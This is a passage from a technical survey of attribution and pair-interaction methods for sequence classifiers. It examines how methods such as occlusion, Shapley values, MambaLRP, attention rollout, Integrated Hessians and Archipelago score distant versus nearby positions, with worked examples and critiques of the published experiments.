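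The design of Hao's counter network implies that the distance between a and b does not affect their scores. In acb, that distance is 2. Adding another hundred copies of c between them leaves the counters for a, b and completed pairs unchanged, because the network's gates keep old counts almost perfectly. The output therefore stays the same, as do the scores for a and b from occlusion, gradient times input, integrated gradients and relevance propagation. Relevance propagation misses the a at distance 102 for the same reason that it misses it at distance 2. A trained LSTM may behave differently, since its gates can let a little of the first symbol fade at every step.

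## Finding out why scores favour some positions

If a trained LSTM gradually loses information about the first symbol of a pair, a low score for that symbol is correct. But a method that considers only nearby positions would give the symbol the same low score even if the classifier retained that information perfectly. These two causes of a low score are easiest to tell apart for methods whose definitions do not depend on distance.

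### Scores with no notion of distance

Exact occlusion scores and exact Shapley values depend only on the classifier's outputs when some positions are kept and the rest are replaced by the baseline. In a Shapley value, the weight of each output depends on how many positions are kept, not on where they are. If these outputs are the same for a pair at distance 1 and a pair at distance 150, both pairs get the same scores.

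A fall in exact scores with distance must therefore come from the classifier's outputs. The classifier may combine distant positions less well on ordinary inputs, or only on inputs with missing positions. Suppose a recurrent classifier preserves A's bit through any number of filler tokens but loses 1% of what remains at every mask token. It can then label every ordinary sequence correctly, whatever the distance between A and B. But exact Shapley values also depend on the output when only A and B are present and masks fill the rest. No masks separate A and B at distance 1, but 149 do at distance 150, where only 22% of the stored bit survives, so the Shapley values fall with distance. Occlusion avoids most of this problem because it masks one position at a time.

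If the software only approximates the scores, the approximation can add its own distance effect. Averaging over randomly sampled orders adds noise but doesn't favour near pairs, while treating neighbouring positions as a group can favour them. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020) uses "occlusion" for replacing a whole contiguous region and "ablation" for replacing individual features.

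Suppose the software slides a window of 10 positions along the sequence and scores each position by the average drop in output over the windows that cover it. Under the OR rule, if A and B both hold a 1, the output drops only when a window covers both. At a distance d below 10, 10 − d of the 10 windows that cover A also cover B, so A's score is 0.9 if B is adjacent, 0.5 at distance 5 and 0 from distance 10 onwards. Under AND, every window that covers A lowers the output, so A scores 1 at any distance. The same software can therefore appear to have a locality bias under OR but not under AND.

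### Forgetting and saturation

Gradients depend on the network's internals as well as its outputs. A simple recurrence shows when a small gradient is correct:

h(t) = 0.95 h(t−1) + x(t)

The derivative of h(t) with respect to the input 100 steps earlier is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006. Because the recurrence is linear, raising that input by 1 raises h(t) by about 0.006. The gradient is tiny because very little of that input remains in h(t).

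When a memory cell is saturated, the gradient is tiny even though the cell still stores the input. Suppose a cell sums its inputs without decay and outputs tanh(c), where c is the total. It receives a 5 at one step and zeros afterwards. The output is 0.9999, and the derivative with respect to the 5 is 1 − tanh²(5), or 0.00018, so gradient times input gives 0.0009. Replacing the 5 with a 0 would lower the output to 0, a change about 1,100 times as large as that score. Integrated gradients gives the correct 0.9999, because its scores must add up to the change in output and only one input changed.

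The gradient in this cell is equally small whether the 5 arrived one step ago or a hundred, so saturation alone doesn't favour late positions. Saturation can favour them in an LSTM, because the latest input also sets the output gate and so can affect the output without passing through the saturated memory.

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, argue that LSTM gradients vanish for early inputs. They write the gradient as a product with one factor per time step and reduce each factor to

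o × (1 − tanh²(c)) × f

where o is the output gate and f the forget gate. This overstates the decay. In an LSTM, each step multiplies the old memory only by f, while the tanh and the output gate act on the stored value once, at the final readout. With f = 0.99, o = 1 and c near 1, the published factor would shrink the gradient to about 10⁻³⁸ over 100 steps. The path through the memory leaves about 0.15. The forget gate can still cause a steep decay, but then the model is forgetting too.

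Their experiments are more informative than the derivation. Each synthetic series had 100 time steps and 100 features of random noise. In one block of steps and features, they added 1 for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. They compared a standard LSTM with one using "input-cell attention", which lets every step read all earlier inputs directly. The overlap in the table is a weighted measure of agreement between the absolute gradients and the absolute input values.

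| Steps with the signal | LSTM: accuracy | LSTM: overlap | Input-cell attention: accuracy | Input-cell attention: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 30 | 53.4% | 0.000 | 100% | 0.103 |
| 30 to 70 | 98.6% | 0.000 | 100% | 0.124 |
| 70 to 100 | 100% | 0.019 | 100% | 0.110 |

The LSTM was close to chance when the signal came early, so its gradient had little to reveal. When the signal was in the middle, the model reached 98.6% accuracy. It must have relied on that block, because the classes differed nowhere else, yet the gradient missed it. An example map from this condition highlights only the last few steps, which contained noise.

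However, the overlap measure is also near 0 for a map with the right pattern but very small values. An LSTM that took the maximum over all its hidden states reached 100% accuracy on the late signal with an overlap of 0.002. A low overlap therefore doesn't prove a preference for late steps.

An experiment on brain scans avoids this problem because it measures the effect of removing features. Each series contained 38 time steps recorded while a person performed a task, followed by 10 at rest, and the network had to identify the task. A model trained on the rest periods alone did no better than chance, yet more than 70% of the top 10% of features by gradient in the LSTM came from the rest period. Removing that top 10% lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 2%, while removing the features that ranked highest in the other network lowered it by 6%. The LSTM evidently relied on task features that its own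 gradient ranked too low.

These experiments used the plain gradient as a stand-in for more complex gradient-based methods, which is questionable because integrated gradients handles the saturated cell correctly. The experiments also varied the location of a signal spread over many steps, not the distance between two positions.

### Later results on time series and state-space models

The 2020 benchmark reports results only for models with more than 95% accuracy, so inaccurate maps can't be explained by a model having learned nothing. It covered recurrent, convolutional and transformer networks on series of 50 steps and 50 features. The methods mostly found the right time steps but not the right features within them. They still did poorly on LSTMs, where masking the features that a method ranked highest reduced accuracy little more than masking random features. When the series had only one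 feature per step, which is closer to text or DNA, the maps for a convolutional network were accurate. Ismail and colleagues don't vary the distance between two interacting positions in this benchmark either.

*On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification* (2023) also reports that explanations of LSTMs highlight only the last time steps, and suggests that the LSTM accumulates what it learns there. If so, the pattern would come from the model rather than the attribution method, but the scores alone can't confirm this. The saliency maps were also highly consistent across windows of the data, with correlations near 1, but maps that always highlight the end of the window will be consistent whether or not they are correct.

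State-space models such as Mamba process a sequence through a recurrence like the one above, but with many decay factors instead of a single 0.95. In Mamba, these factors depend on the current input. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models* that if all the factors in such a layer lie between 0 and 1, a token's influence on a later output decays at least exponentially with distance, at a rate that depends on the largest factor. After 1,000 steps, a factor of 0.95 leaves practically none of the influence, but 0.999 leaves 37%, so the theorem doesn't rule out useful long-range memory. In the Mamba models they measured, influence decayed exponentially both before and during training, which suggests that the architecture is partly responsible for the decay.

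Wang and colleagues also trained classifiers on small images presented as sequences of 1,024 pixels, and read out the answer after the last pixel. They then added noise to the first or last 32 pixels. The table shows the relative loss of accuracy.

| Model | Noise in the last 32 pixels | Noise in the first 32 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 81% | 2.3% |
| RWKV | 68% | 1.6% |
| H3 | 13% | 0.03% |
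| Transformer | 8% | 23% |

This test used no attribution method, so the differences come from the models. An accurate method should favour the end of the sequence for Mamba and the start for this transformer. However, 32 pixels are a single row of the image, which is unlikely to hold four-fifths of the useful information, so the noise probably also disrupted what Mamba had stored from earlier rows. Replacing the last row with pixels from another image would better measure how much the classifier normally relies on it.

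Gradient times input has a separate problem with Mamba. Each block multiplies two signals computed from the same input. For a product ab, gradient times input assigns the full value ab to each factor, so the scores sum to 2ab. Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) correct this in *MambaLRP* by halving the credit, and also treat the decay factors and other input-dependent parameters of the recurrence as constants. On film-review sentences, they measured how much more slowly the output of the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba changed when they removed the lowest-ranked words first instead of the highest-ranked ones. The difference was −0.04 for gradient times input, 0.32 for integrated gradients, 1.16 for MambaLRP and 0.01 for random rankings.

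Another test of MambaLRP hid a passkey among repeated filler sentences, at eleven depths and three context lengths. The highest-ranked tokens matched the passkey's position well, which is evidence that the method can find a distant token, but not that it can recover an interaction between two tokens. MambaLRP treats the recurrence's parameters as constants, so a token gets no credit for changing how the network processes later tokens. Hao's counter network relies on this effect, and relevance propagation missed the first symbol of its pairs. MambaLRP could fail in the same way if A affects the output only by changing how the model stores B.

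In a further test with inputs of up to 8,192 tokens, MambaLRP highlighted mainly the last few tokens but also some throughout the context. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues conclude that the 130-million-parameter Mamba can use distant information. This assumes that the scores are right, and replacing the distant tokens would test the conclusion directly. *MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026) reports a method for image models of the same family that scores higher than MambaLRP in a test that replaces pixels with an average colour. That test doesn't separate near from distant interactions.

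### Methods that assume nearness

Some methods save computation by assuming that nearby positions matter most to each other. L-Shapley computes a position's Shapley value within a window around it and treats everything outside the window as absent. With a window of five positions on each side, A and B can affect each other's scores only up to distance 5. For an input with a 1 at both positions, the scores are:

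| Rule | Within the window, A and B | Beyond the window, A and B |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 1/2 and 1/2 | 0 and 0 |
| OR | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 and 1 |
| XOR, zero baseline | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| XOR, random-bit baseline | −1/4 and −1/4 | 0 and 0 |
| Average | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

Beyond the window, the method discards the interaction and scores each position as if its partner were always absent. This can raise scores as well as lower them. Under OR the scores double, and under XOR with a zero baseline both positions receive high scores only when they are far apart. The XOR scores are misleading because each bit alone would raise the output to 1, but the actual output is 0.

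C-Shapley considers only unbroken groups of positions. Under AND, A gets credit only when it completes an unbroken group that includes B. If positions are added in random order, A must therefore come after B and every position between them. At distance d, A must be the last of d + 1 positions, which happens with probability 1/(d + 1). A's score is 1/2 if B is adjacent, 1/11 at distance 10 and 1/151 at distance 150. In practice C-Shapley also has a window, and A's score is 0 if B is outside it.

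Partition SHAP arranges the positions in a tree. On text, its branches usually contain neighbouring tokens. The method adds or removes whole branches, then divides each branch's credit among its parts. For a single pair under AND, this grouping doesn't change the credit each position gets. If A and B are in different branches, A gets a credit of 1 when B's branch is present and 0 when it is absent, which averages to 1/2. The result is the same if they share a branch.

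The tree does matter for larger combinations. Suppose the output is 1 only if A, B and C all hold a 1, where A and B share a branch and C is far away. Exact Shapley values give each position 1/3. Partition SHAP splits the credit equally between C's branch and the branch with A and B, so C receives 1/2 and the others 1/4 each. The distant position therefore gets too much credit. If the analyst limits the number of runs, the software may also leave a large branch undivided and spread its credit evenly over its tokens, which hides the decisive one.

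Contextual decomposition can score a phrase as well as a word, and analysts usually apply it to unbroken spans. In the generator's example, with A at position 23 and B at 173, the shortest span that contains both has 151 positions. It also includes the E–F pair at positions 88 and 89, so a high score for the span doesn't identify A and B. If the span scores were exact, the analyst could isolate the interaction from four spans:

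score(23 to 173) − score(24 to 173) − score(23 to 172) + score(24 to 172)

The interior is present in all four spans, so its own contribution cancels. But a search that builds phrases by joining neighbours gets no signal leading it to these spans, because a span containing A reveals no interaction until it also includes B.

### Attention scores that favour early tokens

Another family of scores uses a transformer's attention weights, which determine how much information each token receives from every other token in each layer. Attention rollout multiplies the weights along each route from a token to the answer, then adds up the products. Attention flow treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates the most that could flow from the token to the answer.

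In a decoder, the kind of transformer behind most language models, a token can read only from itself and earlier tokens. Jin, Dong and Li (2026), in *RIFT*, use this fact to count the routes. In each layer, information can stay where it is or jump forward. The jumps over all L layers must add up to the distance d between the token and the answer, so the number of routes is

C(d + L − 1, L − 1)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With two layers, there are 2 routes from the previous token and 101 from a token 100 positions back. With 28 layers, the numbers are 28 and about 3 × 10²⁷. If all connections are equally strong, attention flow therefore grows in proportion to d + 1, and rollout grows roughly with the 27th power of the distance. These scores favour early tokens, the opposite of a locality bias towards the answer.

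RIFT scores each token using only its best route. It assigns each connection a resistance, the inverse of its strength, and finds the route with the lowest total resistance. Every route has L connections, so if all connections are equally strong, every token gets the same score.

Jin and colleagues tested these scores on small Qwen3 and Llama models. In most prompts, the model had to look up a letter in a list of records, and in the rest it had to copy a word from a Wikipedia paragraph. They replaced each of 12 tokens per prompt with two other tokens of the same kind, one at a time, and averaged the absolute changes in the model's preference for its answer. The table gives rank correlations from the exploratory phase, which used 192 prompts for each of two Qwen3 models. A negative correlation with closeness means that earlier tokens score higher.

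| Score | Correlation with closeness to the answer | Correlation with the replacement effect |
|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | −0.73 and −0.60 | 0.02 and 0.28 |
| Attention flow | −1.00 and −1.00 | −0.13 and 0.00 |
| RIFT | 0.19 and 0.09 | 0.59 and 0.62 |

On new prompts, attention flow ranked the tokens exactly from earliest to latest in 383 of 384 Qwen3 cases. The replacement effects were almost unrelated to position, so this order came from the method, not from the models.

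On the new prompts for both model families, RIFT's average correlation with the replacement effects ranged from 0.52 to 0.68. The effects are noisy, since those from two different replacements of the same token correlated at only 0.59 to 0.71. But much of RIFT's success comes from separating relevant records from irrelevant ones. In the lookup tasks, a simple indicator of which tokens belonged to relevant records correlated with the effects at 0.65 to 0.70, and among the remaining tokens RIFT's correlation fell to between 0.19 and 0.33.

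The prompts had at most 307 tokens, and the experiment replaced only one token at a time, so it measured no interactions. The counting argument also applies only to decoders. In a model such as BERT, information can move in either direction in every layer, so a sequence of T tokens has Tᴸ⁻¹ routes from any token to the readout, and the count favours no position. Depth matters too. In a four-layer transformer that Jin and colleagues trained, a related score that also combines all routes had a correlation with closeness of only −0.16 when they calculated the connection strengths from derivatives, compared with −0.89 when they used attention weights.

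### Position preferences without any signal

Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, looked for position bias by fine-tuning BERT and ModernBERT, a 2024 successor, on data with no pattern to learn. The data were random sequences of 20 tokens with random labels. One dataset contained only full stops and commas, another mixed the words "table" and "the" with full stops, and another used 20 different tokens, mostly punctuation marks, in random order. Each had 8,000 training sequences. As expected, the models performed at chance, with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy) between 0.33 and 0.55.

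For each test sequence, they recorded which position received the highest score from six methods: Partition SHAP, LIME, the gradient, integrated gradients, and versions of the last two multiplied by the input. Each method thus produced a distribution over the 20 positions. The three bias measures compare such distributions with the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap:

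- Bias-cons is the average distance between models trained with different random seeds. A low value means that the preference is consistent.
- Bias-agg is the distance between the combined distribution from ten seeds and a uniform one.
- Bias-attr is the average distance between one method and the other five on the same model.

| Dataset | Average Bias-agg for position, BERT | Average Bias-agg for position, ModernBERT |
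|---|---|---|
| Words and full stops | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Full stops and commas | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Different tokens | 0.30 | 0.06 |

The gradient differed most from the other methods in five of the six combinations of model and dataset. On ModernBERT with full stops and commas, it strongly favoured the first token.

The bias could come from the models rather than the methods, even though the labels gave the models no reason to prefer any position. For example, a model that performs at chance might output 0.51 if the first token is a full stop and 0.49 if it is a comma. An accurate method would then rank the first position highest in every sequence, although that token is unrelated to the labels. Pre-training, or chance patterns in the training data, could produce such a preference. Kamp and colleagues conclude that the bias probably comes from the method, but this is too strong because, as they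 acknowledge, Bias-agg combines the bias of the model and the method.

Another difficulty is that the effects are small. On the dataset of different tokens, removing the highest-scoring token changed the predicted probability by about 0.01 or less on average. Some position always ranks first, even when all the scores are close to zero, so the distribution of top positions may describe differences too small to matter in a classifier that has learned its task.

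Bias-attr provides better evidence that the methods themselves favour some positions. If two methods give high scores to different positions in the same trained model, the model's own positional bias can't fully explain both results. The methods may still be measuring different things, since a gradient measures the effect of a tiny change and LIME measures the effect of removing words. Agreement among most methods doesn't show which one is right, because several can share a weakness. A model at chance is most useful as a reference. If a method favours the first token as strongly in a model that has learned the task as in one at chance, the high score is weak evidence that the model which learned the task uses that token.

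Kamp and colleagues also trained models to recognise text about causes and effects, with F1 scores above 0.98. Each input had three sentences, either all causal or all non-causal, and the team tested each set in all six orders. If the same sentence contained the highest-scoring word in every order, each position would contain that word equally often. On BERT, the methods slightly favoured the last sentence, especially in the non-causal texts. This design controls for the content of the sentences, but BERT itself may rely more on whichever sentence comes last. Neither task includes a known interacting pair.

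### Separating the model from the method

The missing measurement in most of these studies is the effect of replacing the tokens in the same model. For the generated XOR task, the double-replacement test already provides it. Let f be the output for the original sequence, and let f_A, f_B and f_AB be the outputs with A's bit, B's bit or both bits flipped. If random bits serve as the baseline and the rest of the sequence stays fixed, these four outputs determine the exact scores:

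- occlusion score of A = (f − f_A) / 2
- Shapley value of A = (3f − 3f_A + f_B − f_AB) / 8

For a perfect classifier and two different bits, the formulas give 1/2 and 1/4, as expected. The exact pair score is still a quarter of the measured interaction. The Shapley formula can differ from the exact value over the whole sequence if A or B also interacts with other positions.

The diagnosis then takes four steps:

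1. Calculate the exact score for every test sequence, reversing its sign if the bits match.
2. Run the attribution method on the same sequences, for the same output, and reverse the signs in the same way. For a method without signed scores, such as the length of the gradient, use absolute values in both steps.
3. Average both scores separately for each distance and placement.
4. If the method uses different units, divide each average by its value at distance 1 before comparing the curves.

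An imaginary classifier that weakens at long range shows how to read the results:

| Score of A | Distance 1 | Distance 50 | Distance 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact occlusion | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Method P | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Method Q | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Method R | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Method P is accurate, and its scores decline with distance because the classifier responds less to distant pairs. Method Q's score falls by 0.45 between distances 1 and 150, of which 0.25 comes from the classifier and 0.20 from the method itself. Method R appears to have no locality bias, but its scores don't show that the classifier responds only half as strongly to the distant pair.

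If a method falls short as Q does, further runs can narrow down the cause. For a method that uses masks, the experimenter can repeat the double-replacement test with masks for A and B, and again with half of the filler masked. If the measured effect now falls more steeply with distance, the classifier's response to masked inputs is the cause. If not, the cause may be sampling error, in which case more samples should close the gap. For methods with a window or a tree, widening the window or regrouping the tokens tests the assumption that interacting tokens are close together. For gradients, the experimenter can move A's embedding in small steps from its original value to the other one. If the output stays flat near the original value and then jumps, the network is saturated there.

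Comparing the pairs at distance 180 with the near pairs that the generator puts at the ends of the sequence separates the effect of position from that of distance. If the method scores both kinds of pair too low, it has a position bias. If it fails only on the distant pairs, the distance is responsible. The decoys, C and D, provide another check. If they consistently score higher near the start of the sequence, although flipping their bits has no effect there, the difference comes from the method.

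Measured effects also vary with the rest of the sequence. Jin and colleagues estimated this kind of noise by replacing each token twice, but a bit can be replaced with only one other value. The experimenter can instead redraw the filler, repeat the test and correlate the two sets of effects at each distance. If the two sets agree less at long range, the attribution method's correlation with the measured effects will also fall there, even if the method is no less accurate.

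## Methods that score pairs of positions

The double-replacement test measures the interaction between two positions that the experimenter already suspects interact. Pair-scoring methods compute a similar number for every pair in the sequence. They differ in what they subtract from the classifier's output and how they treat the other positions, and some don't measure an interaction.

### Joint effects

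Group ablation extends occlusion to pairs. It replaces i and j together and records the drop in the output:

group ablation = f(x) − f(x without i and j)

Group ablation measures the joint effect of two positions, not their interaction. In the generator's example, the bits of A and B differ, as do those of E and F, so the label is 2. With random bits as the baseline, replacing A and B lowers the expected label by 1/2. Replacing A and E disturbs both pairs and lowers it by 1. Group ablation therefore ranks the non-interacting pair A–E above the interacting pair A–B. Replacing A and any filler token also lowers the expected label by 1/2, so A–B ties with pairs that contain an irrelevant token.

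Archipelago, which Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, introduced, scores a pair the other way round. It keeps only i and j, replaces everything else, and compares the result with a sequence in which every position is at the baseline:

Archipelago score = f(only i and j) − f(baseline)

In the example, this gives 1/2 to A–B and 0 to A–E, because one bit of an XOR has no effect when the other is random. The method's success depends on the task's rule. In the control task that adds the two bits, A–B would score 1 when both bits are 1, although their interaction is zero.

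Tsang and colleagues chose to score the joint effect because it matches what readers expect. In a film review, "bad" and "awful" interact positively, since the second word lowers the score less once the first is there, but a reader expects a negative score for the two together. On a fine-tuned BERT, their score correlated at 0.84 with human ratings of phrases, compared with 0.29 for the Shapley-Taylor index and −0.02 for the Shapley interaction index. The human ratings measure the sentiment of a phrase as a whole, so this comparison favours joint effects and is little evidence of which method finds interactions. Archipelago has a separate component, ArchDetect, for finding interactions.

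### Interactions averaged over contexts

If T is the set of other positions that keep their original values, the interaction of i and j in that context is

D(T) = f(T, i and j) − f(T and i) − f(T and j) + f(T)

ArchDetect squares D in two contexts, one with all other positions present and one with all of them at the baseline, and averages the two squares. The Shapley interaction index averages D over all possible sets T:

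Shapley interaction index = Σ_T [t! (n − t − 2)! / (n − 1)!] × D(T)

Here n is the number of positions in the sequence and t the number in T. The Shapley-Taylor index of Dhamdhere and colleagues uses different weights:

Shapley-Taylor index = (2/n) × Σ_T D(T) / C(n − 1, t)

With only two positions, T is empty and both indices equal the plain interaction. With more, the Shapley interaction index gives every size of T the same total weight, while the Shapley-Taylor index gives more weight to smaller sets. On average, half of the other positions are present under the first index and a third under the second. Computing either index therefore means running the classifier mostly on inputs with much of the sequence missing, so the baseline matters for all positions, not only for the pair.

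The Shapley-Taylor weights make the single-position and pair scores sum to f(x) − f(baseline), where each single position's score is the effect it has alone, f(only i) − f(baseline). The Shapley interaction index lacks this property. For a product of three bits, x₁x₂x₃, the Shapley-Taylor index gives each of the three pairs 1/3, which sums to the output of 1, while the Shapley interaction index gives each pair 1/2. The two indices agree when a function contains no interactions among three or more positions. The generator's task contains none, and with random bits both indices give 1/2 to A–B and E–F and 0 to every other pair.

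How a method treats context can determine whether it detects an interaction, as in a majority vote. Suppose five positions all hold a 1, and the output is 1 if at least three of them are present. For any pair, D is 1 when one of the other three is present, −1 when two are, and 0 when none or all three are. The Shapley interaction index averages this to 0. ArchDetect also gives 0, because it looks only at the two extreme contexts, and so does the double-replacement test. Only the Shapley-Taylor index is nonzero, at 1/10 for each of the ten pairs. Tsang and colleagues assume that interactions requiring a mixture of present and absent features are unlikely, but a majority vote has such interactions.

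Tsang and colleagues tested ArchDetect on functions of 40 features with known interactions. One function combined two AND rules, each over 20 features, with a simple sum. ArchDetect separated interacting from non-interacting pairs perfectly (an area under the curve of 1.0, where chance is 0.5), while both Shapley indices scored 0.50. Tsang and colleagues say that the other methods were not designed for these contexts. However, the exact value of either index is positive for every pair within an AND and zero for the rest, so the failure presumably comes from the way the software sampled contexts. A pair within an AND of 20 features affects its output only when the other 18 are all present, and random samples can easily miss that case. The features had no order and no distances between them.

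### Second derivatives

The Hessian is the table of second derivatives of f. Its entry for i and j measures how fast the gradient at i changes as j changes, so it is zero if the two don't interact near the input. Jumelet and Zuidema square the entry, which discards the sign, and also test a version multiplied by the input. The Hessian needs no baseline, but like the gradient, it misses effects where f has saturated. The XOR network of Janizek and colleagues was flat at all four inputs, so every entry was 0.

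Integrated Hessians avoids this by applying integrated gradients twice. The first application gives the score of i, and the second measures how much the value at j contributes to that score. For i ≠ j and a baseline b, the result is

Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − bᵢ)(xⱼ − bⱼ) × ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ × ∂²f(b + αβ(x − b))/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dα dβ

For the two-bit polynomials, the second derivative is the interaction, the constant c, and the integral of αβ is 1/4, so Γ₁₂ and Γ₂₁ are each c/4 and together make up half of the interaction. The other half is in the diagonal entries Γ₁₁ and Γ₂₂, which Janizek and colleagues interpret as the main effects of single features. For AND, both diagonal entries are 1/4, although neither bit has any effect alone.

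Networks built from rectified linear units are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero within each piece. Janizek and colleagues therefore replace each unit with the smooth function log(1 + exp(βz))/β when they compute the explanation, without retraining the network. A smaller β makes the function smoother and the integral easier to approximate, but moves the network further from the original.

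The table applies the methods to the input (1,1) with a zero baseline, using the polynomial version of each rule for the derivatives.

| Rule | Group ablation, Archipelago score | Both Shapley indices | ArchDetect | Hessian, not squared | Integrated Hessians, Γ₁₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| OR | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1/4 |
| XOR | 0 | −2 | 4 | −2 | −1/2 |
| Average | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

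Group ablation and the Archipelago score are the only methods that don't distinguish the average from AND, and they don't detect XOR. The scores in the other columns agree up to scale and sign, so any disagreement between them on a trained network must come from the network's behaviour away from the four clean inputs, from the baseline, or from the rest of the sequence.

Janizek and colleagues tested Integrated Hessians on a regression task with ten independent, normally distributed features, in which 20 of the 45 possible pairs interacted. The method found the largest interactions faster than the plain Hessian and two other methods. The paper is inconsistent about whether it also beat a sampled version of the Shapley interaction index. In this task, every value between the baseline and the input is an ordinary feature value, whereas the path between two token embeddings runs through vectors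 that represent no token.

### Formal languages and average relative rank

Jumelet and Zuidema compared all these methods on networks that had learned a formal language without errors. They report results for one-layer LSTMs and mention similar ones for transformers. Each method produces a table of scores with one row and one column per position. For a decisive pair (i, j), they look along row i and rank j's score among the others, from 0 for the lowest to N − 1 for the highest in a string of N symbols:

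average relative rank = average over decisive pairs of (rank of j in row i) / (N − 1)

If the true partner ranks third in a string of 20, the relative rank is 17/19, or 0.89. Random scores give about 0.5, and 1 means that the partner always ranks first. The same value allows a larger error in a longer string. A value of 0.989 means that the partner is on average 0.2 places below the top in a string of 20, but 2.2 places below in a string of 200. The measure also compares scores only within a row, so a perfect value doesn't show that the right pair has the highest score in the whole table.

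The simplest language used the identity rule, which requires the first two symbols to be equal. The corpus had 1,000 strings of up to 20 symbols over an alphabet of three. The table gives average relative ranks for three baselines: a zero vector, symbols from random well-formed strings, and symbols from random corrupted strings. The last two are averaged over many samples.

| Method | Zero vector | Well-formed strings | Corrupted strings |
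|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Archipelago | 0.30 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shapley-Taylor index | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.31 |

The Hessian, which uses no baseline, scored 0.93. The zero-vector baseline did badly with every method, and the two Shapley indices were the only methods that worked with both kinds of sampled string. They worked because, under the rule, replacing aa at the start of a string with bb gives an interaction of 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2, and even a corrupted replacement such as bc gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. With a zero vector, the rule defines no output for three of the four inputs.

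Since the pair is always at positions 1 and 2, this language tests whether a method can find interacting pairs, but not whether it can find them over long distances. A method that ignored the network and always ranked the nearest neighbours highest would score about 0.99 on strings of length 20.

Brackets and palindromes are harder because the position of a symbol's partner depends on the string, and the partner can be up to 19 positions away for brackets and 17 for palindromes. The bracket corpus had 15,000 strings with brackets nested at most four deep, and the palindrome corpus had 5,000 strings over ten symbols. The second half of each palindrome used its own versions of the symbols, as in abBA. For both languages, Jumelet and Zuidema added a matched replacement, which swaps round and square brackets or exchanges each palindrome symbol for another, so that abBA becomes cdDC. Each cell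 in the next table gives the average relative rank for brackets, then for palindromes.

| Baseline | Shapley interaction index | Integrated Hessians | Group ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero vector | 0.555, 0.472 | 0.591, 0.505 | 0.684, 0.450 |
| Matched replacement | 1.000, 0.933 | 0.837, 0.637 | 1.000, 0.980 |
| Well-formed strings | 0.921, 1.000 | 0.723, 0.693 | 0.916, 1.000 |
| Symbols drawn by overall frequency | 0.876, 0.804 | not tested | 0.822, 0.777 |
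| Symbols drawn to fit those that remain | 0.989, 1.000 | not tested | 0.956, 0.939 |

The Shapley-Taylor index stayed within 0.05 of the Shapley interaction index in all these cases. On brackets, changing only the baseline moved the Shapley interaction index from near chance to perfect, a larger difference than between most of the methods. Integrated Hessians never exceeded 0.837 on either language. The plain Hessian scored 0.413 and 0.523, and Archipelago at most 0.554 on brackets and 0.717 on palindromes. Jumelet and Zuidema conclude that Archipelago and Integrated Hessians consistently fail to find the correct interactions. This is fair for these two languages but too strong for the identity rule, where each method was perfect with one baseline.

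The group ablation scores call for caution. If a matched replacement swaps both brackets of a pair, the string stays well-formed and the output hardly changes, so the pair scores about 0 by the published formula. Swapping two unrelated brackets creates two mismatches and a large drop. The correct partner should therefore come last in its row, yet the reported rank is a perfect 1.000. That rank would make sense if the ranking ran from the largest drop to the smallest, but the paper doesn't explain it. Either way, the result doesn't contradict the example of A–E, because it depends on a replacement that preserves the rule when applied to both members of a pair.

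The Shapley interaction index scores 1.000 on palindromes, averaged over all pairs, when well-formed strings are the baseline. It must therefore rank the partner first at practically every distance that was common in the data. This is the study's best evidence that a pair score can find separated positions, although 17 positions is still short and the longest strings may have been rare. Lower averages don't show how accuracy varies with distance. A score of 0.837, for example, could mean slightly wrong ranks everywhere or complete failure on distant brackets.

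### From formal languages to RoBERTa

Jumelet and Zuidema then used RoBERTa, a pre-trained transformer from 2019, fine-tuned to judge whether an English sentence is acceptable. No one knows which words such a model combines, so they used grammar as a stand-in for that knowledge. In "I mixed the sugar into the butter", for example, a parser links "sugar" to its grammatical parent, "mixed". They measured how high each word's interaction with its parent ranked. They kept sentences of at most 14 tokens, for which computing the exact Shapley indices requires at most 16,384 versions of each sentence.

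Group ablation with the padding token as the baseline scored highest, at 0.757. The Shapley interaction index reached 0.746 with a zero vector, and Integrated Hessians reached only 0.577. The ranking of baselines was partly reversed from the one for brackets. The zero vector, one of the worst baselines for brackets, was the best for both Shapley indices. Group ablation scored 0.491 when all missing words were sampled together from real text, compared with 0.938 on brackets.

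For group ablation with padding tokens, the average relative rank fell as sentences got longer, with a rank correlation of −0.38. Jumelet and Zuidema attribute this to the larger number of competitors. However, the measure divides by the number of positions, so random scores would average 0.5 at any length. Words also tend to be farther from their parents in longer sentences, and the model may combine distant words less strongly. The correlation doesn't separate these causes, so it isn't evidence that the method fails at a distance.

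A word's grammatical parent is often nearby, so a method could also score above chance by favouring neighbouring words. The study does not compare the methods with a ranking by distance alone, and later measurements suggest that this comparison would matter. In *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024) computed pair scores for GPT-2 and BERT on Wikipedia passages of up to 50 tokens. The scores fell steadily as the two tokens moved apart and as the pair moved away from the word the model had to predict. At a given distance, grammatically closer pairs tended to interact more, especially in BERT.

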